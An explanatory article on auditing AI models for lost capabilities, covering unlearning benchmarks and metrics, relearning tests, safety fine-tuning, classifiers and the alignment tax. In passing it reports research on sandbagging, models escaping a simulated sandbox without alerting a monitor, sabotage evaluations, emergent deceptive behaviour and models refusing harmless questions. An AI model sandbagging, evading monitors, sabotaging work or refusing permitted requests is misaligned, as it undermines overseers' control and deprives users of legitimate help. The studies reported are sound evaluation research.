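The problem resembled delirium. It began suddenly, had a cause outside the model's stored knowledge, varied from hour to hour and cleared up when engineers fixed the cause. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's technical account, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A tester whose requests all went to healthy servers would have found nothing wrong with Claude, just as a doctor testing a delirious patient during a clear hour may find little wrong.

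Unlike delirium, the routing fault affected only some requests at any moment. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began and 16% in the worst hour. If an affected request was 30 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, the average score would have fallen by 0.24 points at the start and 4.8 points in the worst hour. Even if only 3% of answers changed between right and wrong from one test to the next, an auditor would need more than 30,000 questions to detect the 0.24-point drop. Individual users could notice the fault sooner because a conversation sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company's internal checks missed the faults at first and that users' complaints helped to find them.

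Repeating the test on another day helps, but it is better to run the old and new versions on the same servers and alternate between them, question by question. A fault is then likely to affect both about equally.

In spring 2026, there were complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour, and a new instruction told the model to keep its replies short. Anthropic found that the instruction alone caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. These changes lowered performance by worsening elicitation, and the company could reverse them without training the model.

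### Can anyone show that a capability is gone?

The more a capability depends on elicitation, the harder it is to prove that a model lacks it. An auditor can always try another prompt, and that prompt might work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states that a model's result can always be improved somehow, so there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done".

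An audit of what a model knows has to exclude elicitation that supplies the missing information, or the idea of capability becomes useless. If an auditor pasted a page on nerve agents into the prompt, the model would answer questions about them correctly even if its developer had removed that knowledge. This would test reading rather than stored knowledge. Training the model on enough chemistry texts would also supply the missing information.

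Even with such prompts excluded, testers can't try all the others, but an audit can state its *elicitation budget*, the effort its testers made before they stopped. Model B's auditor might report that, with 40 prompts, 64 sampled answers to each and no further training, the model produced facts about nerve agents no more often than a retrained reference model did with the same budget. Another auditor can check that claim. A safe's rating is limited in a similar way, since it gives the time the safe can resist particular tools.

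The DeepMind report suggests matching the effort to what a motivated bad actor would make, although it calls the right amount an open question. That standard suits the nerve-agent questions. For general chemistry, the auditor wants to know what ordinary customers will lose, and few of them will try 40 prompts. The two parts of the audit can therefore have different budgets, as long as both versions of the model get the same budget within each part.

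Model B may still have a fact that testing within the budget did not elicit. Someone may later invent a better technique, and a model that is sandbagging might not respond to any of the 40 prompts. One well-checked success can show that model B still has the fact, but any number of failures shows only that this much effort did not elicit it. If the developer keeps both versions, an auditor can repeat the comparison when better elicitation techniques become available.

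## Auditing unlearning: intended and unintended losses

An unlearned model should have lost the material in the forget set and kept everything else. How a method works partly determines which of these goals it is likely to miss.

### How unlearning methods work

#### Training against the forget set

Ordinary training lowers a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts a text. For each token the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *TOFU* (2024), which introduced the benchmark about 200 invented authors, tested several methods that work through the loss. The simplest is gradient ascent:

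1. The training program shows the model a question from the forget set, together with the correct answer.
2. It calculates the loss on the answer.
3. It adjusts the weights slightly to raise the loss, which makes the answer less probable.
4. It repeats this for the whole forget set, several times over.

The loss has no upper limit. It is about 0.1 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, 6.9 when the probability is 0.001, and 13.8 when it is 0.000001. The program can therefore keep changing weights long after the answer has become improbable, and those weights also serve other purposes.

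*Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set. If $L_F$ is the average loss on the forget set and $L_R$ the average loss on the retain set, it minimises

$$L = -L_F + L_R$$

A third method raises the loss on the forget set while holding the model to its original probabilities on the retain set. A fourth trains the model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions from the forget set. Unlike gradient ascent alone, these last three methods are designed to preserve answers about the other invented authors.

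#### Disturbing internal representations

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*, which represent the text inside the network. The second kind of unlearning disturbs the activations that dangerous text produces. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes one such method, CUT, a forerunner of RMU:

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model.
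2. The training program runs dangerous text through the model and sets a target for the activations at one layer. In CUT, the target is the frozen copy's activations, shifted in the direction that separates the prompt "You are a novice" from "You are an expert". RMU uses a random direction instead.
3. The program adjusts the weights to bring the activations closer to the target.
4. It also runs harmless text through both copies and penalises any difference between their activations.

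With $h$ for the modified model's activations and $h_0$ for the frozen copy's, the program minimises

$$L = \mathrm{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h - \text{target}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h - h_0\rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly it protects the harmless text. That text came from Wikipedia, because text closer to the forget set tended to teach the knowledge back.

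CUT updates only three layers, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as also working on a short window of layers. The other layers keep their original weights, so they may still hold some of the dangerous knowledge. Layers before the modified ones work as they did in the original model, while layers after them receive scrambled activations.

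### Why unlearning needs two references

Suppose model B answered 80% of questions about nerve agents correctly before unlearning. A model retrained without the forget set would score 35%, because general chemistry helps with some of the questions. Three unlearning methods give these results:

| Score after unlearning | Fall from the pre-modification baseline | Distance from the retrained reference | Progress |
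|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 25 above | 0.44 |
| 35% | 45 points | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 70 points | 25 below | 1.56 |

The baseline shows how much the model lost, and the retrained reference shows how much it should have lost. The last column combines them with a formula from *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026):

$$\text{progress} = \frac{|s_{\text{unlearned}} - s_{\text{before}}|}{|s_{\text{retrained}} - s_{\text{before}}|}$$

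The paper then caps values at 1, which would give the second and third methods the same mark, although the third has gone too far. A score of 10% on four-option questions is well below chance, so the model must be avoiding the right answers or failing to answer at all.

#### TOFU's forget-quality test

TOFU is designed so that retraining a reference model takes little compute. It uses fictional authors, whom a model can learn about only during fine-tuning, so researchers can create the reference by fine-tuning another copy without the authors in the forget set.

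The test first measures how strongly each model prefers correct answers. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong version of the same sentence says romance. For each question, the *truth ratio* is

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of the wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

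with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that remembers the author will usually have a low ratio. A model that never learned about her has less reason to prefer either answer.

The researchers calculate $R$ for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained reference. They compare the two collections of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_u(t)$ be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $t$, and $F_r(t)$ the same share for the reference. The test finds the largest gap between them:

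$$D = \max_t\,|F_u(t) - F_r(t)|$$

If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.5 but only 30% of the reference's are, $D$ is at least 0.4. The test converts $D$ into a $p$ value, which TOFU calls *forget quality*. A low value means the two models clearly differ, so the unlearning has failed.

A high $p$-value is weaker evidence of success, since it may only mean that the test had few questions. A gap of 0.2 gives a $p$ of about 0.4 with 40 questions, but below 0.000001 with 400. TOFU's own results do not have this problem, because no method reached 0.05 even on the smallest forget set, which covered two authors.

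A ruined model can also pass. If it writes random words, it may give right and wrong answers similar, very low probabilities, and its truth ratios may match the reference's. TOFU therefore reports forget quality alongside *model utility*, the harmonic mean of nine scores on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. One very low score sharply reduces a harmonic mean. If eight of the scores are 0.8 and one is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71 but the harmonic mean is 0.08. On the larger forget sets, the models that reached high forget quality had become unusable.

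*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality depends heavily on whether the test uses the original answers or reworded ones.

#### Why a score can be too low

*MUSE* (2024), a benchmark built from news articles and books, distinguishes *under-unlearning*, in which the loss on the forget set stays too low, from *over-unlearning*, in which it becomes abnormally high. Over-unlearning can reveal what the developer removed. For example, if a hospital removes one patient's records from a model, and the model then assigns that patient's name a far lower probability than any other unfamiliar name, an outsider can infer that the model once contained those records.

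MUSE's privacy-leakage score is 0 for the retrained reference model, negative for under-unlearning and positive for over-unlearning. On the news articles, *GROM* (2026) reports scores above 100 for NPO and gradient difference, and −3.8 for its own method. Someone who looked only for the lowest score on the forget set would have missed the over-unlearning by NPO and gradient difference.

#### When retraining costs too much

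*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers a substitute for a retrained model in one common case, where a company fine-tunes an open model on private records and later has to remove some of them. The original open model can stand in for the retrained one because it never saw those records, but it also never saw the records the company is allowed to keep.

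Miao and colleagues correct for this with a validation set of similar records that neither model has seen. They run both models on it and treat the difference as the effect of the permitted records. They then adjust the open model's results on the forget set by that difference, and compare them with the unlearned model's results, again using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They count only the words that carry the answer, such as the name in "The author of the Harry Potter series is J.K. Rowling". Otherwise, a word-overlap measure can rate the same sentence with the wrong name above a correct answer in different words.

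The substitute does not work for knowledge from the first stage of training, such as model B's knowledge of nerve agents, because no earlier version lacks it. Researchers often aim for the chance level instead, but that target can be too low. Miao and colleagues give a multiple-choice question about how a writer's father influenced her works on leadership. Most people who had never heard of her would still pick the option that he provided practical examples of leadership.

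A developer can also test the unlearning method beforehand by teaching one copy of model B some invented chemistry, training a reference copy without it, and applying the method to the first copy. A good result would support the method, but would not prove that it works on knowledge spread through the original training data.

### Whether the material is gone

A model can score near chance on a test without having lost anything it learned. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered a model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point. The method redirects activations while the model runs and leaves every weight unchanged, so whatever the model had learned was still in the weights. Even so, new work such as *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) treats lower WMDP scores as a sign of stronger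 forgetting.

Looking inside the model can also mislead. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tested one TOFU answer, "historical fiction", with two methods, scored on a scale where 1 means fully erased. The first method applied the model's final output step to its earlier layers and looked for the answer there, which gave 0.80. The second, activation patching, tests whether the activations can still produce the answer, and it gave 0.21. Unlearning can change how a model encodes a fact, so a fixed decoder like the first method's can miss a fact that the model can still use. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the problem. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) concludes more broadly that evaluators should check a model's answers and also whether its internal activity resembles that of a retrained model.

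#### Text derived from the forget set

A developer who removes a novel from a model may also want the model to lose what it learned from the novel, including the characters and plot. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether common measures of unlearning detect if this knowledge is gone. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget set, the data to be unlearned, and had it write new sentences. They kept the sentences that this training had made more probable but whose representations were far from the forget set's. They argue that a reliable measure should give similar results for these sentences and for the forget set.

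They applied seven measures to 18 unlearned models, which makes 126 comparisons. In 77 of them, or 61.1%, the two averages differed by more than half a standard deviation. The results varied by forget set:

| Forget set | Comparisons | New sentences looked less forgotten | New sentences looked more forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fantasy novel | 42 | 38 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 42 | 15 | 2 |
| Biological weapons | 42 | 15 | 7 |

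For the novel, the measures nearly always made removal look more complete than it did on the derived sentences. The evidence for the other two sets is more mixed.

Jia and colleagues deliberately looked for sentences that would expose a weak measure and did not compare the results with a retrained reference, so the 61.1% is not the share of models that kept the knowledge. A model generated the sentences and a filter kept only fluent ones, so a model never trained on the novel might also assign them fairly high probability. The study gives good reason to distrust a low score on the forget set alone, but it does not show how much knowledge remained.

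#### Recovery by further training

Many researchers test unlearning by training the model a little more and checking whether the removed material returns, which it often does. *BLUR* (2025) tried three unlearning methods on several datasets. In every case, further training brought the answers closer to the original ones, even when the new text had little to do with the removed subject, though related text brought back more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that harmless data, separate from the removed content, could restore it.

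Some methods resist relearning better than others. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retaught a model two of five forgotten topics and asked 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after the shortest training and 9 after the longest. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" replies quickly regained the material. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but fell short of retraining.

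Recovery is only informative in comparison with a model that never had the knowledge. Suppose an auditor gives model B and a retrained reference the same further training, on text that contains none of the answers:

| | Before further training | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B after unlearning | 35% | 70% | 35 points |
| Retrained reference | 35% | 45% | 10 points |

The reference had nothing to recover, so its 10-point gain must come from something else, such as a better grasp of chemistry. The other 25 points are evidence that unlearning left usable traces of the removed material in model B's weights. Without the reference, the auditor might have attributed all 35 points to those traces.

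*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) shows that the reference's gain can be real. It studied knowledge-graph embeddings, simpler systems that store facts as links between names, and found that retrained models also regained some of the missing facts. The paper notes that earlier researchers had named the lack of a reliable reference as the open problem in such tests.

If the training text contains the answers, the unlearned model's gain may be ordinary learning, and only a faster gain than the reference model's suggests that some of the knowledge remained. If the unlearned model started below the reference because it refused to answer, part of its gain may come from guessing again. Recovery also doesn't show that ordinary users can get the material, since most of them cannot train the model. Recovery matters most for a model whose weights anyone can download.

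A failure to recover the material shows only that it did not return within the elicitation budget, as with prompting and repeated sampling.

### What else the model lost

*The WMDP Benchmark* used MMLU to check for unintended losses. After unlearning with CUT, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on dangerous biology, but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. The MMLU average hid large drops in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the forget sets. A model that lost 25 points in each of two subjects and nothing in the other 55 would lose only 0.9 points on average.

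TOFU found a similar pattern when it applied gradient difference to a Llama model. Performance fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts. An auditor should therefore examine material near the forget set most closely.

#### Knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for losses that standard benchmarks miss. They defined a *knowledge hole* as a valid question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer is not in the forget set.

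The researchers made two sets of questions for each unlearned model. For the *adjacent* set, a language model wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set, without input from the unlearned model. If the forget set explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, an adjacent question might ask about mixing ingredients in a kitchen.

For the *latent* set, the researchers trained another model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. This question-writing model earned the highest reward when a valid question made the unlearned model produce gibberish. They collected the questions that earned this reward, removed invalid ones and any that could be answered from the forget set, and thinned out near-duplicates.

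A language model then marked the answers from 1 to 10. A mark of 1 usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish:

| Method | Adjacent questions marked 1 | Latent questions marked 1 | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain penalty | 75.2% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPO with retain training | 31.7% of 161 | 82.3% of 300 | 53.5% → 53.6% |
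| RMU | 45.7% of 105 | 98.7% of 75 | 58.5% → 57.4% |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 98.7%", is the last entry in the third column. The RMU model got the lowest mark on 74 of 75 questions. The researchers had selected those 75 because the model had failed them during the search, so the figure doesn't measure how often it fails ordinary questions. It shows that a search can find such failures in a model whose MMLU score fell by about one point.

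The adjacent questions give a better idea of the damage near the forget set, because the researchers wrote them without looking for failures. Before unlearning, no answer to them was marked 1. The RMU model could not coherently answer a question about how virology relates to other sciences. For a laboratory that uses model B for ordinary chemistry, a loss like this could matter more than a small change in MMLU.

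The experiment has no control modification, so it does not show how many holes any further training would create.

Ko and colleagues tried to fill the holes by training the LLMU model on the questions it had failed. Its answers to the adjacent questions recovered, but the share of harmful answers to the forget set rose from zero to 10% or 90%, depending on the training method, and a new search found more holes. Unlearning again with the failed questions in the retain set kept harmful answers at zero, but further searches still found holes. A follow-up on models that handle images, *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), reports preliminary evidence of the same problem.

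#### Finding changes nobody thought to test

A search for bad answers can miss other changes, such as a new habit of avoiding details. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a method that starts without a list of abilities to test:

1. Both versions of a model answer the same prompts, which the researchers have grouped by topic.
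2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes in words how the versions differ.
3. A second language model gets that description and a fresh answer, without knowing which version wrote it. It scores how well the answer fits the description of each version.
4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the versions. A correction for the number of descriptions keeps the expected share of false ones among those confirmed to about 5%.

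To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personalities. In every run, prompts on other subjects were enough to reveal it.

They then compared a Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter:

| Prompts | Differences proposed | Differences confirmed (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 0 |
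| Sentence openings, many about real people | 50 | 10 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 15 | 0.7 |

On the sentence openings, the unlearned version more often left blanks, gave vague replies or assigned people the wrong roles. The effect was mild. Given one answer from each version, the second language model's scores would put the two in the right order about 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

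The method serves partly the same purpose as a relative's report in a dementia assessment. A wife may tell the doctor that her husband no longer finishes his stories, although no test covers this. DSM-5 requires both a concern of this kind and an objective test. In the method, the first language model's output serves as the concern, and the second model checks it on new answers. The method compares both versions' answers directly, whereas the wife has to compare from memory. But she has seen her husband in every part of daily life, while the method covers only the prompts someone chose, and it would have found nothing if those had been only the personality statements.

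A confirmed description may reflect only a change of style. If the method reports that model B has become vague about solvents, the auditor still has to write questions about solvents and give them to both versions.

### Comparing methods at the same cost

One unlearning method may remove more of the forget set while another keeps more of everything else. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, make such methods comparable by first restoring most of what each one damaged. They mix the weights from before and after unlearning:

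$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the unlearned one. The researchers choose the largest $\alpha$ that keeps performance on the retain set close to its original level, then compare how much knowledge of the forget set remains.

They measure memory by *extraction strength*, the share of an answer that the model can complete after seeing the shortest sufficient beginning. If it needs the first 5 words of a 20-word answer to produce the other 15, the extraction strength is 0.75. These are the results for a Llama model that had to forget 5% of TOFU's authors:

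| Method, after calibration | Retain set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gradient difference | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Original probabilities on the retain set | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| "I do not know" replies | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Before calibration, gradient ascent scored near zero on the forget set, which made it look like the best removal method, but it also scored near zero on the retain set because it had severely damaged the model. When mixing restored the retain-set score, most of the forget-set score returned too.

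The calibration is not exact. Gradient ascent ended with a higher retain-set score than most other methods, which makes its removal look somewhat worse. The ranking also depends on the task, since gradient difference did best when the model had to forget 1% or 10% of the authors. Because Wang and colleagues do not use a retrained reference, a method that removes too much could still rank first.

Calibration helps a developer choose a method, but an auditor who has to approve a particular model should test the weights the developer plans to release.

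### Auditing fact by fact

An average over the forget set can hide individual facts that survived. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, found that MUSE's 100 questions per dataset covered only 0.8% of the facts in its news articles and 7.1% of those in its books. Their tool, LUCID, converts a text into a list of facts, each consisting of two names and the relation between them, such as "Harry Potter – attends – Hogwarts School". It then has a language model write about four questions for each fact:

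| | Facts in the forget set | Also in the retain set | Facts left to test | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 24,763 | 7,851 | 16,912 | 69,609 |
| Books | 41,123 | 13,869 | 27,254 | 111,855 |

About a third of the facts in each forget set also appear in the retain set. A model retrained without the forget set would still have learned those facts, so an unlearned model should retain them. An audit that counts their retention as a failure makes unlearning look worse than it is. In one comparison, including them raised the measured overlap with the correct answers from 19.7% to 26.1%. A developer who tried to lower that figure might remove facts the model should keep.

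Jiang and colleagues report about a thousand times as many remembered facts as the original benchmark detected. Most of that increase probably comes from asking roughly 700 to 1,100 times as many questions. The increase shows how much a short test can miss, but not that the models remembered a larger share of the material.

LUCID treats two facts as the same only if the names and the relation match exactly. If a news article in the forget set calls someone the head of a company and one in the retain set calls her its chief executive, LUCID may miss the overlap. An auditor who finds that model B still reproduces a supposedly removed fact should therefore check whether the retain set states it in different words before reporting a failure.

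## Auditing fine-tuning for safety

Safety fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behavior without changing its knowledge, so any drop in performance on ordinary questions is unintended. But a lower score after fine-tuning may reflect little or no loss of knowledge.

### Why the score fell

The model may refuse to answer or give a worse answer. Companies also often add a *classifier* to the finished product, a separate AI system that screens each request before the model replies and can block it or pass it to a substitute model.

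Suppose model B's developer trains it to refuse requests about weapons, then releases it in a chatbot with a classifier. An auditor asks three harmless questions before and after:

| Question | Before | After | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which gas forms when bleach meets ammonia? | Chloramine | "I can't help with that." | The model refused |
| How many moles are in 36 g of water? | 2 | 18 | The model got it wrong |
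| Which protein carries most of the copper in blood? | Ceruloplasmin | Transferrin | The classifier sent the question to a substitute model, which got it wrong |

An ordinary benchmark gives zero for all three later answers. To tell them apart, the auditor has to test the modified weights on their own as well as the finished product. Here are the results for 100 harmless questions, with a classifier that simply blocks what it flags:

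| | Earlier weights | Modified weights | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 68 | 61 |
| Wrong | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Refused by the model | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Blocked by the classifier | – | – | 12 |

The score has fallen by 19 points. The classifier accounts for 7 of them, because the last two columns use the same weights. To divide the other 12, the auditor checks how the earlier version did on the 12 questions that the modified weights refused. If it got 9 of them right, refusals cost 9 points, and the remaining 3 come from the 88 questions that both versions answered:

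$$80 - 61 = \underbrace{9}_{\text{refusals}} + \underbrace{3}_{\text{worse answers}} + \underbrace{7}_{\text{classifier}}$$

The only evidence that the model has become worse at chemistry is its 3-point loss, which could easily be chance on a test of 88 questions.

A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Developers can find out by testing a *helpful-only* version, which has no safeguards. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks), Anthropic describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run such a campaign alone, so the model that refused also lacked the ability. A later model's helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk, according to the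 company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic called that result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

Refusals can also distort a comparison between models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether models could get out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do, without alerting a monitor. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. But Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, and the 45% leaves those out. If the refusal rate was the same in that sandbox, the share of all runs that ended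 in an undetected escape was

$$(1-0.64)\times 0.45 \approx 0.16$$

Counting refusals as failures would give a success rate of 16%, which might suggest that Mythos 5.2 was hardly better at escaping than its predecessors. The 45% success rate in runs where the model made an attempt is a better guide to its ability, although those runs may not be typical of the rest.

In some tests, refusals leave almost nothing to measure. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused the work, and a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it.

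### The same model with different safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved users. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Mythos 5 lifts some of these safeguards. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag. When other software connects to Fable 5 directly, flagged requests are refused unless the developer chooses to retry them on Opus 4.8.

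Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never involved the substitute, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. That average says little about a user who mostly asks about science. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports how the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways:

| | Opus 4.8 answers blocked questions | Blocked questions count as wrong |
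|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index barely moves, but the science score falls by 37.62 points. The two science scores also reveal roughly how well Fable 5 did on the questions that reached it. The 37.62 points are blocked questions that Opus 4.8 got right, so the classifiers must have blocked at least that share of the test. They cannot have blocked more than 44.44%, because Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it received was therefore at least

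$$\frac{55.56}{100-37.62} \approx 89\%$$

and possibly 100%. An auditor who saw only the 55.56% might have reported a severe loss of scientific knowledge.

The classifiers, not the model itself, blocked about two-fifths of an ordinary science exam. Anthropic's system card for the two releases reports very low refusal rates on harmless prompts about sensitive topics.

A later pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, appeared in September, again with identical weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), compares their results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity safeguards had intervened. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between two independent scores would have a standard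 error of about 2.8 points. The 5.1-point gap is only 1.8 times that, so paddo is too quick to call it real on the basis of the individual standard errors. Both configurations attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would give a clearer answer and show whether the losses occurred where the safeguards intervened.

On two other benchmarks in the same release, blocked tasks scored zero, so a reader needs to know each test's scoring rule before comparing the size of the losses.

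A product's score can also change later even if the weights don't. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page links to an announcement that the company had adjusted Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. The substitute model can also vary by topic. Anthropic's help page lists Opus 5 for blocked biology requests and Opus 4.8 for blocked cybersecurity requests. According to the same page, the classifiers read files and search results as well as the user's message, so a harmless question can be blocked because of an attached document. An auditor who tests a public product has to record the date, the access route and which model wrote each answer.

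The gap between Fable and Mythos measures the effect of the safeguards around the model. It cannot show what safety training did to the weights, because both configurations had the same training.

### The alignment tax from 2021 to 2026

The alignment tax is the part of the capability loss that comes from training. Askell, Bai and colleagues discussed it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) as the worry that models trained to behave well would be less capable than models without that training. The mild methods they tried did not reduce the performance of their large models.

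In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on people's preferences between answers. The model got worse at reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP benchmarks), common sense (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Mixing some of the original training text into the new training reduced all of these losses. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

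The effect of fine-tuning also seemed to depend on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues found severe capability losses in small models. Their models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights improved on questions asked without worked examples and did as well as before when the prompt included examples.

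OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning. Across the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the model scored 73.7% before and 74.0% after. But its confidence in an answer, which had closely matched its chance of being right, became less accurate. On part of MMLU, the average mismatch rose from 0.007 to 0.074, where 0 is a perfect match. An audit that checked only the number of right answers would have missed this decline.

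None of these studies separated safety training from training for helpfulness, so they cannot show how much of any change came from safety training.

#### The safety tax in reasoning models

Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and safety training can interfere with it. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Safety Tax*. They applied two kinds of safety training to separate copies of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. SafeChain uses examples with reasoning before a safe answer, while DirectRefusal pairs harmful requests with one short thought and a refusal.

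| | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | GPQA Diamond (198) | MATH500 (500) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but cost 31 points of average accuracy. SafeChain cost 7 points and left many harmful answers in place.

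The averages give the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH500. Chance could easily explain SafeChain's 10-point drop on AIME, a net loss of three problems, but not DirectRefusal's net loss of 214 problems on MATH500. However, accuracy alone does not show why the model solved fewer problems. It might have refused some or lost some mathematical skill. It might also have learned to think briefly, in which case a prompt that asks for longer reasoning could recover part of the loss.

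Other researchers found a much smaller loss of capability. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) trained several reasoning models on 1,000 carefully selected safety examples. Safety scores rose by an average of 40% across four benchmarks, while scores on five reasoning tasks fell by an average of 1.1%. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained models on refusal examples using LoRA, which limits how training can change a model by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. The models became about as safe as with full training, and their results in mathematics, science and coding did not decline.

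These results suggest that the capability lost in fine-tuning depends on the examples and the training method. A developer cannot assume that a loss measured for one combination applies to another, and would have to measure it again for each model.

### When later training weakens safety

When a developer fine-tunes a safety-trained model for another purpose, such as customer service or mathematics, the safety-trained version becomes the baseline. Refusal and honesty are the abilities that might decline.

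Huang and colleagues' reasoning model is an example. Its developers trained an existing chatbot to reason at length, which made it better at mathematics but much worse at refusing harmful requests. The original chatbot gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the test requests, and the reasoning model to 60.4%.

Even ordinary training data can make a model less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama chatbot on a public collection of everyday instructions, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

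*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws also changed its behavior outside coding. The fine-tuned model gave hostile or deceptive answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model almost never did. A control copy fine-tuned on similar requests with secure code almost never did either, which showed that fine-tuning on code alone was not the cause.

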